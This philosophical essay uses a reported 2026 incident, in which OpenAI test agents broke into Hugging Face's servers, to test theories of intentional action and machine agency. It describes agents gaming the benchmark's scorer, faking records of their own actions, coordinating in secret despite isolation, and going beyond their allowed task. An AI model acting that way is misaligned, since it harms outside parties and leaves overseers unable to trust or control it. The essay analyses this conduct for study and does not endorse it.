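In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

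The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a specified weakness. The agent had to break into the program through that weakness and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

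The agents soon learned to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They did not submit them because they expected an automatic scorer to read the records of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They spent much of the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the break-in. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the flags they already had.

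METR describes the agents throughout with words like "expected" and "looked for", which imply that the agents have something like beliefs and aims. The theories of intentional action disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. But METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly seeking information about how the scorer worked.

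METR's main evidence is what the agents wrote as they reasoned. METR had other AI agents read the records of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every motive they found. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or in other agents' records, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure. Because so many agents had several tags, the tags are weak evidence for any one motive over the others. A second classification, of each agent's primary motive, is stronger evidence that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or get access to it, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records.

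METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. The tagging agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had been deceptive. So the conclusion is plausible for the group, but we can infer little from it about any single agent. One of the attack's main coordinators merely hoped that other agents' hidden logs would contain something new.

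Written reasoning can also misdescribe what caused a model's behaviour. But the agents' actions also fit the explanation that they were trying to fool the scorer. Many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they would have doubted there was a solution to steal. They had also tried several other ways of fooling the scorer before any of them found a way into Hugging Face. Activity against Hugging Face fell after the break-in produced nothing useful about the scorer, though many of the agents' runs had also ended by then, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

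An experimenter could test the explanation more directly by giving a new group of agents the scorer's source code. Agents that wanted to know how the scorer worked would no longer have a reason to break in, but agents that wanted solutions still would. METR couldn't run this kind of test on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

### What the theories say about the break-in

Suppose that METR is right, and consider a typical agent that joined the attack to learn about the scorer. Whether it joined on purpose depends on the theory of intentional action.

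| Theory | Did it join on purpose? | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Probably | Whether its aim of passing and its belief about the scorer caused its commands in the right way |
| Planning | Probably | Whether it held to a plan that shaped what it considered next |
| Practical knowledge | Disputed | Whether it knew what it was doing without reading back its own record |
| Velleman's | Possibly | Whether it acted partly because the action made sense in light of motives it took to be its own |
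| Behaviour-only | Yes | Whether crediting it with this aim and belief reliably predicts what it does |
| Self-interpretation | Unknown | Whether it could class its commands as its own decisions, rather than slips or interference, and use the result |

The agents' mistake about the scorer is good evidence for the behaviour-only verdict. An observer who knew only how the test really worked would expect an agent with a valid flag to submit it. She would have to credit the agents with a false belief to predict that they would spend days trying to fool a check that didn't exist.

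A causal theorist also needs to know that this belief produced the commands, which the records alone can't show. Researchers could test this by changing the model's representation of the scorer while the model runs and checking whether its commands change. Anthropic's researchers changed Claude's answers in a similar way, by swapping one concept for another.

The evidence of planning is unusually good because the agents discussed their plans with each other. One agent had prepared a script that would report on the scorer after the agent's run ended. The agent estimated the risk to its task at above 10% and the chance of any benefit at below 5%, and deleted the script minutes before submitting. Another agent promised to take part in a risky experiment, tried to put it off, and apparently decided to keep its promise when a third agent pressed it. An agent that only reacted to the latest message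 would have no commitment to honour, though in this case the latest message was a reminder of the promise.

The dispute over practical knowledge is about whether an AI system can give reasons at all. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney apply Anscombe's account mainly to people who use AI tools. A man who lets a program shade part of his drawing may be unable to say why the program shaded it that way, and so knows less about what he is doing. They also hold that AI systems can only simulate giving reasons, because people learn to give reasons among other conscious beings who can understand and challenge them.

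The July agents did challenge each other's reasons. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first seems to have complied. Zhang and Varshney could call this a simulation too. On that view, the agents' lack of consciousness would keep them from acting intentionally, whatever they know about their own actions. Zhang and Varshney would then need a further argument to show that Anscombe's question "Why?" applies only to conscious beings.

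Velleman's theory is hard to apply for a different reason. Many agents announced what they were about to do and then did it, like his robot that went into the closet partly because it had said it would. They may have done so just to keep the others informed. On Velleman's view, they would also need to be drawn to actions they could make sense of, and we can't tell from the records whether they were.

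METR wasn't testing for self-interpretation, but its report contains some suggestive episodes. One agent told the others that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an unwanted response. Others triggered their own alarm scripts by mistake and apologised for the false reports. These agents classed something they had done as a mistake and acted on that judgment, a step that the experiments with injected concepts didn't test. But they could have discovered their mistakes by reading the message board, as an outsider could, so the episodes don't show that an agent could tell a command it had decided on from one that random sampling happened to produce.

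Even if an agent acted intentionally, we still have to determine which results it intended. Some agents developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions so that the scorer would accept their flags. A falsified record could also mislead a person who read it. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. If that is right, they intended to fool the scorer, and any deception of people was mostly a side effect.

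### Does a machine's purpose belong to its designer?

Some sceptics would reject every "yes" and "probably" in the table, on the ground that a machine has no purposes of its own. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, examines this suspicion. If a machine's design fixes what it is for, its actions seem to be only an extension of its designer's, even when they surprise the designer. He finds a particularly forceful version of the argument in a 1981 paper by Lynne Rudder Baker:

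1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, an entity must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Baker took the second premise from Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend to do something is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". No description of the thinker can replace "I" here. Oedipus, for example, could sensibly demand that someone find the killer of Laius, because he didn't know that he was the killer. Baker added that someone who can't think of himself in the first person can't think of his thoughts as his own. Her argument therefore implies that agency requires a demanding kind of self-interpretation. She held that machines can't achieve it, because applying rules to outside information about oneself, however much there is, never compels the conclusion "that's me".

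Berkich replies that people don't need such thoughts to form intentions either. A caveman called Thog would lose time if he had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before climbing. On Davidson's account, Thog needs only to want to escape and to believe, of himself, that climbing will let him. He must represent himself somehow to have that belief, but he needn't be self-conscious. Baker herself later allowed that a dog digging up a bone reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself.

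Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming was too narrow. It fits a wind-up toy car that follows notches someone has cut into a plastic disk, but not a car that cuts new notches when it meets an obstacle. Machines can learn by trial and error, and engineers can let programs evolve until they do a job in a way that nobody understands. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control, but they mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and concedes that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

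The rovers worked out means that nobody had supplied, but their destinations still came from mission control. A sceptic can therefore say that their purposes weren't their own. It is harder to say this of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and they often noted in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the agents weren't carrying out a plan of OpenAI's.

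OpenAI's ignorance doesn't by itself show that the agents had a purpose. A factory owner may not know that a machine is leaking oil, but the machine has no purpose in leaking. Unlike the machine, the agents got past a series of obstacles to reach Hugging Face's data and connected this with the aim of passing the test. An aim can be an agent's own even if it came from elsewhere, so the sceptic can't rule out purpose just by tracing this one back to OpenAI's instructions and training. A builder who steals bricks to finish a job steals them on purpose, even though he got the aim of finishing it from a client.

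### Rational about means, silent about ends

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby propose a stance between Dennett's design stance, which they think credits some artificial systems with too little, and his intentional stance, which they think credits them with too much. Someone who takes this "AI-stance" agrees with the sceptic in treating a system as unable to compare, evaluate or reconsider ends, but disagrees in treating it as fully rational in choosing means to a given end.

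Strasser and Wilby first reject two reasons for denying that machines can act at all. The first is Davidson's view that beliefs come only in large, connected sets, so that nobody can intend to pour coffee without understanding what pouring is and that coffee is a liquid. They object that infants and some animals seem to act together with others without such a rich system of beliefs, and that Davidson leaves no room for children to develop one gradually. The second is John Searle's view that mental states are biological. They answer that living things may be only one kind of agent.

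The AI-stance fits the Mars rovers well, but it fits the July agents less well. Strasser and Wilby expect the intentional stance to fail to explain a system's behavior outside the domain it was designed for, but when these agents left their assigned task, METR could still explain what they did by their aims and beliefs.

Some of the agents also seemed to weigh ends. One with a very large budget left considered ending its run early so that others could learn about the scorer. It noted that this would forfeit its own chance, but decided that the sacrifice was rational because it had almost no chance anyway. A defender of the AI-stance could say that this agent was still choosing means to a fixed end, such as getting as many agents as possible to pass, but nothing in METR's account suggests that the task gave it that end. The end may have come from training, since a researcher noted that the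 agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

This makes "silent about ends" a doubtful description of some current agents. It doesn't refute Strasser and Wilby, who proposed the stance only for systems that interact with people and left interactions between machines to later research.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model sampling its next token is not making a choice for which it could be morally responsible. He thinks responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. Such an agent must have states that are about things *for the agent itself*, and must be able to take its actions as its own. He holds that language models meet neither condition.

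Keshet explains the requirement about states by comparing a person with a thermometer. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. He thinks a model's output is like the thermometer's reading. The model has learned which signs follow which, and he doubts that adding images and sound has yet connected models firmly enough to the world.

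He argues that a model doesn't take actions as its own, because randomly giving different answers to the same prompt doesn't make it the author of any of them. He says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one. They select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, and he denies that they recognise one reason as better than another.

A system that samples tokens might still choose, even though Keshet is right that picking a token at random isn't choosing. If an engineer removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token, we would still have to ask whether the model chooses. Each sampling step also selects only one token, whereas the agent that deleted its script compared risks and benefits over a long stretch of text. Describing every step as a calculation doesn't rule out a decision on this larger scale, just as Davidson thought a neurological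 law wouldn't rule out reasons.

Keshet describes models as learning to predict the next token of existing text, with no sampling during training. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training makes those that score well more likely. METR mentions such training as a possible source of one of the July agents' habits. A history of success and failure might give a model's states functions, much as Ruth Millikan thinks evolution does for animals. The model could then be mistaken and not merely faulty. Keshet would need to show why this isn't enough.

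Keshet's requirement that agents attribute actions to themselves is close to the self-interpretation account. He says there is no evidence that models do this, but the July agents apologized for their actions and Claude disowned a word that a researcher had inserted, which is at least weak evidence. His conclusion is about responsibility, though, and intentional action may require less, as the example of the cat stalking a bird suggests.

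### Evidence that doesn't depend on fluent language

People readily see minds where there are none. In a classic experiment, viewers of a film of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict and fear. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, think that this tendency is especially hard to resist when language is involved, and call it "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Even the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts ChatGPT as a speaker. They recommend judging each capacity separately, on its own evidence.

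This advice is useful for reading METR's report. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the other agents, but this is poor evidence of excitement because models learn from people who write like that. The agents' misguided efforts to fool the scorer are better evidence that they had an aim and a belief, because we would explain those efforts the same way even if every message had been unemotional.

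Freire and colleagues also offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives and constraints remain grounded in human design and use. They intend the term to avoid assuming human-like intentions. It fits the July agents' origins, but it fits their behavior less well because they ignored the constraints that people had set.

Some philosophers have argued that language models may have beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether a model has internal representations of the right kind and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them. They find stronger evidence for the representations than for the dispositions.

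The July agents provide some evidence of dispositions. Many of them pursued one aim in several ways, switching when one failed, and some saved notes on the message board so that they could continue after a reset. But they all faced much the same test and could read each other's messages, so their persistence may be better evidence about that situation than about what the model would pursue elsewhere. This is a serious problem for the claim that the model has a lasting desire to cheat, though it hardly affects the claim that the agents were trying to fool the scorer that week.

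### The model, the run or the character

If the agents had goals, the goals could have belonged to the model, to a particular run of it, or to a character it was playing. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single model, and many of them gave themselves names. The agent that proposed the email and the agent that vetoed it may well have been runs of the same model. If we attributed both decisions to the model, we would have to say that it both wanted to send the email and wanted not to. It is clearer to attribute each decision to a run, and general tendencies, such as persistence, to the model.

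But a goal can outlast a run. The agent that founded the message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent carried on the work, assigned parts of it to hundreds of others, and picked a name to distinguish itself from its predecessor. As when a new manager takes over a project, each agent has the goal in turn, and written records carry it from one to the other.

We can say that a model writing a story about a break-in is only playing a hacker, as an actor can play a burglar without wanting to steal anything. That explanation works less well when a harness carries out the commands the model writes. If the actor leaves the theatre with someone's real silver, we can't explain the theft just by saying that the burglar is fictional.

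The idea of a character may still help explain why the agent had its goal. Researchers could give the same model the same task under different names and descriptions. If it attacked outside servers only when the description suggested a hacker, the goal would depend on the character. We would have more reason to attribute the tendency to the model if it attacked them under every name and description.

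### What depends on the answer

For prediction, identifying the right goal matters more than settling whether an agent literally has one. If the July agents wanted solutions, hiding solutions more carefully should discourage similar attacks. If they wanted to understand the scorer because their tasks were impossible, removing the impossible tasks and telling agents how scoring works would help more. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators can use the intentional stance to identify a motive, but they need the design stance to find out where it came from.

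Keshet holds that responsibility for what AI systems do stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them, while Strasser and Wilby think that people and machines might share moral responsibility within a limited domain. They suggest that people may deserve a smaller share when a machine acts too fast or too unpredictably for them to intervene, and they ask whether liability insurance could help make artificial systems accountable for what they do. But a company can often foresee that it won't be able to supervise thousands of agents closely. If it runs them anyway, it is responsible for that decision whether or not the agents act intentionally, just as an employer can be at fault for failing to supervise an employee who steals on purpose.

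Freire and colleagues point out that a system can have agency without experiences, welfare or a claim to moral concern. Some of the July agents wrote about "sacrifice" and "permadeath" when they risked ending their own runs. An agent might have ended its run on purpose, to help the others, and still have lost nothing that mattered to it. Showing that ending the run harmed the agent would require evidence that its existence could go well or badly for it, and the success of its plans doesn't provide that.
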